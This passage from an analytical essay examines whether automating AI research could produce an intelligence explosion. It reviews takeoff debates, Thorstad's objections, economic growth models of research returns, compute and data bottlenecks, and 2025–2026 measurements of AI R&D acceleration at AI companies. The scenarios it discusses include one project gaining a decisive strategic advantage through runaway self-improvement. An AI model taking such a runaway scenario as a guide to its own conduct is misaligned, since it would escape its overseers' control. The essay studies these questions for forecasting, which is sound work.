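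- k well above 1 on short timescales, an "explosion". One system rewrites its software or obtains much more hardware, and races ahead without having to wait for new chip factories.

Yudkowsky favours the last. His evidence is that evolution did not need exponentially more time to produce each large gain in the intelligence of human ancestors. He adds that people have never been able to use science to give themselves bigger or faster brains, whereas an AI could do the equivalent, so human economic growth may be a poor guide. But Fermi could calculate k in advance because he understood neutrons and uranium, and Yudkowsky says nobody has a comparable understanding of the algorithms behind thought. He presents the size of the returns as an open problem.

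The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky over whether one system could race ahead. Their exchange was published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), "foom" being slang for a sudden takeoff. Hanson argued that progress comes mostly from many small innovations scattered across the economy, which firms copy, buy and sell, so a single project would have to out-innovate everyone else combined. Yudkowsky understands Hanson to expect that AI would shorten the world economy's doubling time to between a month and a year. An economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so Hanson's scenario also involves very fast growth, but spread across the economy rather than concentrated in one project.

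The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed that the explosion would be sudden. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he argued that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it. Developers will use the mediocre one as soon as it is worth the cost, so progress will already be fast when the better one arrives. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At recent growth rates a doubling takes around twenty years, so he too expected an extraordinary change.

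The record since then favours Christiano on the order of events, because partial help came first. Ord lists AI systems that found better methods for training neural networks in 2016, designed a faster way to multiply matrices in 2022, and by 2026 were writing code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. A late threshold like the one in Fermi's pile is still possible, since people can contribute heavily up to the point where the loop sustains itself. Neither objection counts against the existence of a route. Hanson and Christiano both accept that AI will speed up its own development, but they reject the scenario in which one project leaves the rest of the world behind within days. Much of Bostrom's case for a decisive strategic advantage depends on that scenario.

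### Thorstad's objections to the growth assumptions

Thorstad goes further and doubts the acceleration itself. He questions the claim that the intelligence of self-improving systems will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level.

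Thorstad first argues that growth this fast, kept up for this long, would be extraordinary, so the claim that it will happen needs extraordinary evidence. A commenter on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a forum post that condenses his paper, replied that the world economy has grown roughly hyperbolically over the very long run, so continued growth of this kind would not be extraordinary. Thorstad's paper contains a good answer. World population also grew hyperbolically for a long time, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and forecasters now expect a plateau at around 11 billion. The long-run record therefore makes further acceleration less outlandish but gives no assurance that it would last.

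**Ideas get harder to find.** Researchers make the easy discoveries first. Each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. The research behind Moore's law became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the chip industry kept up the pace only by spending vastly more. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with machines would not remove it.

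He also uses the chip figures against Bostrom's example, which wrongly assumed constant effort, and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising. Whether it has depends on whether progress is measured in doublings or in added transistors. Each doubling took more effort than the last, but it also added twice as many transistors, so the effort per added transistor fell steeply.

The commenter on the summary pointed out that progress can accelerate even as each doubling gets harder, provided that research effort grows faster than the difficulty. In the chip figures, difficulty rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. At one doubling every two years, that period contains about 21 doublings, so difficulty rose by roughly 14 per cent per doubling. Suppose that AI programs did all the chip research, and that doubling chip power doubled their research output. The available effort would then double each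 time while the required effort rose by 14 per cent, so each doubling would take about 57 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took two years, an infinite series of doublings would take less than five years in total.

This shouldn't be taken as a forecast, because it assumes that doubling computing power doubles useful research, and that factories and experiments speed up along with the programs. But it does show that diminishing returns alone don't rule out an intelligence explosion. The outcome depends on how two rates compare, which researchers have since tried to estimate with growth models.

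**Bottlenecks.** If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest cannot be sped up, the process runs only ten times faster. Thorstad thinks some steps in AI development will be hard to speed up, such as mining materials, building chip plants and generating power. This is his best objection to a very fast takeoff, because a single slow step can hold back the whole loop.

This objection is much weaker as an argument against danger. Ord notes that even a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would pack a decade of AI progress into each year. Most laws and institutions would be unable to keep up. But a constant speed-up would only bring AI sooner to a point that human researchers would have reached anyway.

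The best recent chips use transistors only about ten atoms wide. Packing them more tightly takes more power than a chip can safely carry, and new chip plants cost billions of dollars. Thorstad expects any path of improvement to run into similar limits eventually.

Chalmers accepts that such limits exist but sees little reason to think that human intelligence is close to them, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the maximum. That seems right, and it leaves a lot of room for systems well above the human level. But practical limits could be much nearer than the ultimate one. Ord lists several, including the best performance possible from silicon chips, from neural networks, or from the training data that developers can obtain. An explosion could stop at any of these, perhaps well short of the near-omniscient machine that some writers imagine.

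**Intelligence lags behind hardware.** The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which Thorstad finds implausible. He also cites a survey which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. If intelligence behaves the same way, it could grow exponentially only if computing power grew much faster than exponentially.

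The transistor figure is weaker evidence than it looks. For most of those fifty years, hardly any of the new hardware ran programs that could learn, so we can infer little from the comparison about what extra hardware does for a system that learns.

The survey poses more of a challenge, and Ord responds by questioning the scale used to measure progress. Chess players' Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of about ten to one, and a player 800 points above has odds of about a hundred to one. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating grows linearly while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Ord doubts that either scale is clearly the natural one.

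This much weakens Thorstad's chess example, but it also causes trouble for the other side. If intelligence grows by 10 per cent per generation on one scale, it grows by equal steps on a logarithmic scale, and each step is a smaller percentage of the total than the last. The proportionality thesis therefore holds on the first scale and fails on the second, although the machines are the same. Chalmers conceded in 2010 that for any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails, and he relied instead on measures that match people's intuitions about intelligence. But intuition is a poor guide to a system a hundred times more intelligent than a person, and it is unclear what "a hundred times more intelligent" would mean.

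Ord finds that if a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm, so growth this extreme appears on both scales. Realistic cases involve milder growth, where the choice of scale can change the conclusion, including whether growth is faster than exponential.

### More labour without more intelligence

One way round the problem is to measure the amount of intellectual work done instead of intelligence. The commenter on the summary thought the best arguments for an explosion do this. If investment in AI research lowers the cost of a researcher's year of work fast enough, the amount of research done could grow hyperbolically. Machines might then do orders of magnitude more intellectual work than people, even if no single machine were much cleverer than a good human scientist. The commenter argued that this would have much of the same practical effect as an intelligence explosion.

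Unlike intelligence, labour has a unit, so developers can in principle measure how many researchers' worth of work their systems do and what it costs. Ord observes that several recent models take this approach, and that they describe an explosion of efficiency or labour rather than of intelligence. He regards them as something like a lower bound, since AI systems that could do all this research could also work on becoming more intelligent, but he says that nobody has yet properly modelled an actual intelligence explosion.

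A labour explosion might produce a collective superintelligence, depending on how well the work divides up. A million competent researchers can test a million drug candidates at once, but they may not find an idea that none of them is able to have. So the reply largely answers the practical side of Thorstad's scepticism, but it does not refute his narrower claim that nobody has shown that machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

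### What the argument establishes

The argument shows that a route is possible. Thorstad's objections don't show that self-improvement cannot lead to superintelligence, and he says himself that they don't make it physically impossible. Chalmers argues persuasively that intelligence can exceed the human level, and the chip example shows that a loop can keep accelerating even as progress gets steadily harder.

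The intelligence explosion argument doesn't meet the standard of mechanism. Good, Chalmers and Bostrom all describe a loop, but none of their versions has an agreed unit for the key step, from a better system to a better designer. A defender could therefore dismiss any unfavourable measurement of growth by saying that intelligence means something else. The labour version could meet the standard, because it replaces that step with quantities that developers can measure. The argument also leaves out part of the route. Chalmers's third premise starts with a system already more intelligent than any human. His first two premises are supposed to lead there from present technology, but they name several methods without tracing the steps of any.

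A single comparison involving Turing, a trend in transistor counts and the evolution of human ancestors are far from enough evidence that returns stay high over dozens of generations. But Thorstad's conclusion that the hypothesis deserves little confidence is harder to justify than his criticism of its defenders. His examples of falling research productivity come from fields in which the product did not do the research. The crucial figure for AI is how much additional research a better system contributes, and neither side had measured it.

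## What would have to be true for automated AI research to run away?

Economists have long used equations that relate research effort to technological progress. Applied to AI, these equations can define how much research a better system contributes. Most recent models concern a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms, data and code drive the acceleration while the stock of computer chips hardly grows. Software allows the fastest loop because a developer can use an improved system for research almost at once, whereas factories need time to produce better chips.

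*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop. AI systems that are good at research enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better systems, which enlarge it again.

Automating AI research could greatly increase the amount of research labor from the start. OpenAI's computers can generate roughly 10¹³ tokens (fragments of words) a day, and AI systems on one research benchmark produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, the computers could do the work of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way, but even the low estimate is 2 million, and the leading companies employ thousands. They assume that a system as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems, but it might cost far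 more.

### The condition for acceleration

Whether the second step keeps the loop going depends on how hard further improvements are to find. Chan and colleagues use this equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software, for instance how much work a system does with a given amount of computing power, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves.
- E is effective research labour.
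- λ (lambda) says how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the workforce doubles the speed of progress. If it is lower, researchers partly duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) says how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a constant workforce improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, it adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage falls.

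Now suppose AI does all the research. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many automated researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β), where c = k^λ

The growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually compare the two as a ratio, r = λ/β, and call it the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort improves software enough that the next doubling takes less time, so progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, growth gradually slows.

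For their worked example, Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling therefore takes about 76 per cent as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software progress now takes to halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. Nine doublings then take

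4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By that point progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what first took a year takes about five weeks. The table compares this with a steady pace and with a case in which λ is 0.2 below β.

| Time in months | λ − β = 0.39 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second doubling | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
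| Fifth doubling | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 | 4.5 | 13.6 |
| All nine | 17 | 40 | 75 |

All three cases end with software 512 times as good as at the start. The explosive case gets there in 17 months, compared with about 40 at today's pace. That is a large speed-up, but smaller than the word "explosion" suggests. Most of the acceleration would come later, if the trend continued.

The example starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump in pace when millions of automated researchers first arrive. It also assumes that computing power and data never run short. Its value for λ, 1.40, is suspiciously high. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, since a higher value means that doubling the workforce more than doubles the speed of progress.

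This affects the timing more than the condition for acceleration, because r depends on the ratio of λ to β, while the speed depends on the difference between them. With r unchanged, progress takes about 23 months to become ten times as fast if λ is 1, and about 44 months if λ is 0.5. The estimate of 17 months is therefore much less certain than the claim that progress would accelerate at all, which is itself uncertain.

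### How well do researchers know r?

The figures for λ and β come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and are averages over three fields of AI. To measure research effort, they counted published papers in each field. To measure results, they used estimates of how fast software efficiency had improved. Their central estimates of r lie between about 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90 per cent intervals are very wide:

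- computer vision, 0.73 to 2.09
- reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), 0.38 to 2.71
- language models, 1.07 to 3.21

Two of the three intervals reach well below 1. The intervals also don't account for every possible error in the method. For example, counting papers about language misses ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" in today's language models, which draw heavily on work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill call values of λ above 1 in earlier work unrealistic. They say the data are too poor to determine λ and β separately, but they hope the ratio of the two is more reliable.

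They also estimated r without using paper counts. If software has improved at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. For OpenAI after late 2022, they estimate that computing power grew at 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85 (in natural logarithms). They give computing power about two-thirds of the weight, so inputs grew at about 1.15. Software efficiency grew at 1.1, or roughly threefold a year, so r comes out at 0.96.

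The threefold estimate may be too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold, r is 2 by the same arithmetic.

But the article also describes evidence that some innovations save more computing power the larger the training run. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Much of the apparent progress from new ideas may therefore come from using a few old ones on ever larger computers. Developers could not repeat those gains with a fixed stock of chips. The experiments imply software progress of about 2.2-fold a year, which would put r at 0.7, but this estimate relies on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

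So r can be 0.7, 0.96 or 2 depending on a single input, which makes the model a weak basis for a forecast. But it improves on the older argument because it can be tested. A measurement of r clearly below 1 at fixed computing power would count against the loop. The model therefore meets the standard of mechanism for one link of the route, from automated research to faster research.

The condition r > 1 applies once AI does all the research and nothing else runs short. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version. Suppose that making algorithms 1 per cent more efficient makes AI systems x per cent more capable, and that making AI systems 1 per cent more capable speeds up the search for better algorithms by y per cent. Progress accelerates if xy > β. The condition λ > β is the special case in which x = 1 and y = λ.

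This version is useful because x and y can change. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself but is getting stronger. The loop could pass the threshold and later fall back below it if a shortage of something else made extra capability less useful.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If a laboratory suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers but the same computers, they might choose so well what to test that they needed fewer experiments, or they might spend most of their time waiting for computers to become free.

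Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Above 1, labour and computing power can replace each other well enough that a shortage of one doesn't stop progress. Below 1, the scarce input sets a limit. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive what an explosion requires in each case. In the notation above:

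| σ | What an explosion requires |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β, as before |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β, where γ is the weight of computing power in research |
| Below 1 | β < 0, so ideas get easier to find |

The last requirement is very demanding. If ideas got easier to find, human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, and Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible.

One study estimated σ, which measures how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other, from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies shifted their spending towards it, as firms do when one input can replace the other. This gives σ = 2.58. But frontier models also grew enormously, so the price of an experiment at close to full scale rose faster than wages. If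 progress depends on experiments of that size, the companies shifted their spending towards experiments even as these became more expensive, because they could not do without them. On this assumption, the estimate is σ = −0.10, statistically no different from zero, which would make extra researchers useless without extra experiments.

The data cannot show which of the two versions is right. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. For the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of possible full-scale experiments never changed. The first version is also less robust than they suggest. They describe the results of all their checks as similar, but a different way of pricing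 computing power lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1.

The intermediate case, where σ is 1, also counts against an explosion. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power has a weight of about two-thirds, which in this case would cut every estimate of r to a third. Their highest estimate, 1.89 for language models, would fall to 0.63.

The best reply is that experiments don't have to be large. Researchers already predict how a big model will perform by extrapolating from small ones, and automated researchers might learn to do this better. A fixed skill at extrapolation makes no difference to Whitfill and Wu's conditions, but a skill that kept improving would have the same effect as a growing supply of experiments. More efficient algorithms would not help in the same way, because they reduce the compute needed for the frontier model and for the experiment by the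 same proportion.

Ho and Whitfill propose testing this directly, for example by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much they discover. Such a test would be more useful than further analysis of the 27 observations, but it would be expensive, since checking whether a result holds at the frontier may require a frontier training run.

Even if a shortage of computing power eventually stopped the loop, it would take time to do so. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, quotes an argument from Epoch AI that a software-driven acceleration could continue until computing power became the bottleneck, and that nobody has a good estimate of when that would be. AI could also help to produce more computing power. In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, Forethought puts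 the chance that the software loop alone would sustain acceleration at about 50 per cent. It gives about 65 per cent for a loop through better chip designs and 80 per cent for one through building more chips. These figures are judgements based on qualitative arguments. The chip loops seem more likely to sustain acceleration, but they depend on factories and so would move more slowly, giving people more time to respond.

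### Data

Better training data may account for much of what researchers call software progress, and data can run short as well. Chan and colleagues report a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. Human experts may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems that outperform them.

Developers have found a way around this in mathematics and programming. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and the model learns from the correct ones. This method partly suits AI research, since a system can change a training procedure and measure whether the result improved. It suits biology much less, because experiments on cells take days or weeks and give noisy results.

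Some of the largest efficiency gains come from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute. But somebody has to train the larger model first. Distillation therefore reduces the compute needed for existing abilities, which allows more automated researchers, but by itself it doesn't produce a system better than the larger model.

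### Tasks that only people can do

Automating most of AI research is different from automating all of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as a large set of tasks. People can do all of them, and AI can do a share of them. Progress feeds back through capability, which is the share of tasks AI can do, and through efficiency, which is the amount of work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

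Improving efficiency or capability alone isn't enough for AI research to run away. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the tasks AI still can't do. With gains in capability alone, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks, and the automated workforce doesn't grow.

The human bottleneck depends on how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. Suppose AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks and has unlimited computing power. If extra work on one task cannot compensate at all, Thorstad's bottleneck argument applies and total research rises at most tenfold. At Tadepalli's preferred elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61, the limit is about 370-fold. That allows a huge acceleration, but research can keep growing only if the human share of tasks keeps shrinking.

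Tadepalli therefore gets two versions of r, and both must be above 1. The efficiency version is 1.07 (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52), and the capability version is 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). Both are above 1 in 49 per cent of simulations that draw the inputs from ranges meant to span the published evidence. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion. The more useful finding is that efficiency gives the lower r in 80 per cent of the simulations. How fast efficiency improves also affects the outcome more than all the other inputs combined.

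The capability figure is large, but the method behind it is open to doubt. Tadepalli infers the share of automated tasks from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete on a test made up mainly of software work. This assumes that how long a task takes people determines how hard it is for AI. If some short tasks are hard to automate, such as deciding which question is worth asking, the share of tasks left to people could stop shrinking while the measured task length kept rising.

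Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, look beyond software. In their model, progress in one field of research helps others, and a richer economy pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. Like Tadepalli, they ask how fast the share of work AI can't do shrinks, rather than whether AI can do everything. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain.

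### Training runs and generation time

A frontier training run can take three months or more, and adding researchers doesn't by itself shorten it. The equation for A leaves out this delay. It treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain improved the research force as soon as somebody found it.

Ord puts back the delay between one system and the improved system it helps to build, called the generation time. Ord compares this with a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. These steps are too short to matter for a microphone, but in AI research each one may last months.

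In the standard equation, any r above 1 produces a vertical asymptote, meaning that A goes to infinity by a definite date. An asymptote is much harder to get if progress comes in separate steps. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of generations fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite however large the gains are.

Ord proves that growth reaches a vertical asymptote only if two conditions both hold:

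1. The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many generations.
2. The gains add up to infinity.

The first condition requires generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough. If successive generations take 12 months, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, infinitely many of them fit into 24 months, and even a small, constant gain per generation is enough to produce an asymptote. If they take 12 months, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on (12 divided by the number of the generation), the times still shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so there is no asymptote, however large the gain per generation.

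In the 17-month example, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks. If a generation still took three months, each system would have to be more than 50 times as good as the one before to keep up that pace. Developers can avoid some of the delay by improving a model after its main training run, and more efficient training would shorten the run. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats long training runs and fixed computing power as the two main obstacles, and concludes that both have plausible workarounds. Nobody has shown how much these workarounds can help.

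The process can still be dangerous without an asymptote. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, then 30, and so on. It never reaches infinity, but it grows about 310-fold in the first year.

Developers also cannot easily get around the minimum by choosing a quicker loop. An AI can rewrite its own scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds. Designing a better main training run takes months, and replacing today's most advanced method of making chips could take decades. Ord expects the quick loops to run out of improvements early, because each changes only a small part of what makes a system good at research.

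### Where the acceleration would stop

Ord thinks that generation time would probably fall for a while and then reach a floor. If each generation still improved on the last by a constant percentage, the explosion would have four phases:

- Phase 0: people do the research, and A grows exponentially at today's sort of pace.
- Phase 1: AI takes over more of the work and generation time falls. The growth rate itself rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
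- Phase 2: generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
- Phase 3: improvements run out, and A levels off.

In this picture, the equation with r above 1 describes only phase 1. How much faster phase 2 is than phase 0 depends on how far generation time can fall, so Ord suggests requiring companies to report generation time.

The level at which A settles in phase 3 matters just as much for the route to superintelligence. Some limits are far above human ability. Even a perfect reasoner could not predict a chaotic system for long, and the best hardware would have to run on the energy of one star until its owners could reach others. The limits of silicon chips, neural networks and training data might be much lower. Training data, for example, leave out much of what people know but never write down. Later systems might also inherit some weakness of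 the system that started the explosion.

An explosion could therefore happen and still stop short of superintelligence. Two explosions with different starting points could also end at different levels. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, and say that nobody knows how much progress is possible before it does.

### More researchers or better ones

Ord pointed out that an explosion of labour need not be an explosion of intelligence, and better estimates of r would not remove this limitation. When A measures how efficiently a system runs, a rise in A only adds more researchers. Ho and Whitfill remark that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably change little.

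In Chan and colleagues' second reading, A measures how efficiently developers can train a system, so progress produces more capable systems instead of more of them. To keep the same equation, they have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to this efficiency, which they call potentially questionable. Ho and Whitfill explain why this assumption could make the estimate of r too low or too high. A slightly more intelligent researcher might be worth a great many ordinary ones, which would raise r. But intelligence may have grown much more slowly than efficiency, so measuring output by intelligence would lower r.

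Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe. Dividing research into tasks helps with this problem, because adding copies doesn't help with a task that none of them can do. Within each task, though, Tadepalli still lets greater numbers make up for lower ability.

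Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making algorithms score better on tests of AI research, from the broad capabilities that most valuable work requires. Automated AI research needs only narrow capabilities to accelerate, but a superintelligence also needs broad ones, including in many fields where no program can check the answer within minutes.

Ord argues that the length of task an AI can complete could in principle go to infinity, and that this would show only that the AI was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. It might still be unable to learn from a few examples or come up with an original idea.

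## What do the measurements of 2025 and 2026 show?

Every growth model of automated AI research depends on an estimate of how much the research speeds up when the AI systems doing it improve. In 2026, the leading developers began to release relevant data. The data come from different stages of the work, and the gains are smaller at stages closer to the final product. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, engineers produce about eight times as much code as they did in 2024, but the models seem to be improving about twice as fast.

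### Code, spending and self-reported productivity

The most detailed company account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic bases the figure on the lines of production code it can trace to Claude. The figure is probably too low, because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and ordinary code generators produced some of the remaining code.

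The share of lines of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much work it has taken over. Claude could reach 80 per cent by adding four lines for every line that people write, without replacing any of theirs. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that Anthropic's developers still had to check the code line by line, because the model too often invented something that did not work.

The eightfold rise is in lines of code merged per engineer per day, between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, argued (2026) that it still implies that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output, provided that the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. In a textbook formula, the effect on output depends on s, the weight of code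 among the inputs to research. If the other inputs stay the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^s, which is 2 if s is a third but only about 1.2 if s is a tenth.

Staff estimates of their own productivity are higher and less reliable. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already found, in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, that a similar staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way the company framed the questions.

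Controlled experiments have found much smaller effects, although they cover earlier tools and a different group of programmers. In early 2025, METR found that open-source developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they used AI. In a later study, which METR (2026) described in February, developers from the original group took 18 per cent less time with AI, which makes them about 1.2 times as fast. New recruits took 4 per cent less. Both of the later results were statistically compatible with no effect. METR thinks the speed-up could be much higher for the developers and tasks missing from the experiment because of selection effects.

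Anthropic has also said that the share of work done with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. This measure is more relevant to self-improvement than a count of lines of code, because it concerns who steers the work. But a person still decides what the work is for. Staff also presumably hand over the easiest tasks first, so the 26 per cent may include a much smaller share of the tasks that hold back progress.

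A chart from OpenAI's September 2026 account, which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced, shows how much the median OpenAI researcher spends on coding agents, programs that write and run code with little supervision. The figure rose from close to zero in February to about $600 a day by late August, equivalent to $150,000 over 250 working days. Most of the increase came after late July. Willison's best guess is that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending is good evidence that researchers now rely heavily on agents, but their output may have grown by much more or much less than their spending.

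### Experiments and research judgement

Claude is very good at experiments when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up. By April 2026, Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and that nobody should expect the same speed-up in real training runs.

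In a second test, Anthropic gave the agents more freedom. They designed all their own experiments to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers, and scored the agents by how much of it they closed. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using about $18,000 of computing and 800 hours of combined running time, roughly ten times the hours two people work in a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

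Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had made a poor choice about what to do next, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked it for the next step. Another Claude model, acting as judge and able to see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the person's 64 per cent of the time. In November 2025 the figure for the best model was 51 per cent. In 127 other cases, where the person's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, the judge would prefer Claude's suggestion about 42 per cent of the time overall.

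*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, from a project co-led by the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, gave agents a harder test of judgement, which the project calls a shadow evaluation. The test used two unpublished papers under submission to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote each paper stated its main question, agents tried to answer it and write a paper of their own, and the same researchers reviewed the results. Because the human papers were unpublished, the agents could not look up the answers.

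The agents had six days and thousands of dollars for computing and model use, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the AI as Normal Technology team's summary of its own work. They completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either research question, and the team clearly rejected both papers. The agents' failures included a lack of creativity and poor judgement about what makes research publishable.

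Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were judging AI against their own work. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released newer models since, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the rejections don't show what the best agents can do now. But the contrast with Anthropic's supervision experiment, where the agents had a score to improve, is still informative. In the shadow evaluations the agents had to work out for themselves what would count as progress, which is closer to deciding how to build a better AI system.

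Anthropic replies that few advances in AI depend on brilliant ideas, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents with mediocre judgement could still speed up research a great deal while people choose the direction. The best way to test this is to measure whether the models improve faster.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on that point is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time at the company for eleven weeks, ending on 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic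 gave them free use of its models. They did not try the unreleased models themselves.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most but not all of the team supported this conclusion.

The published part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main result, which is that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made roughly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its old pace.

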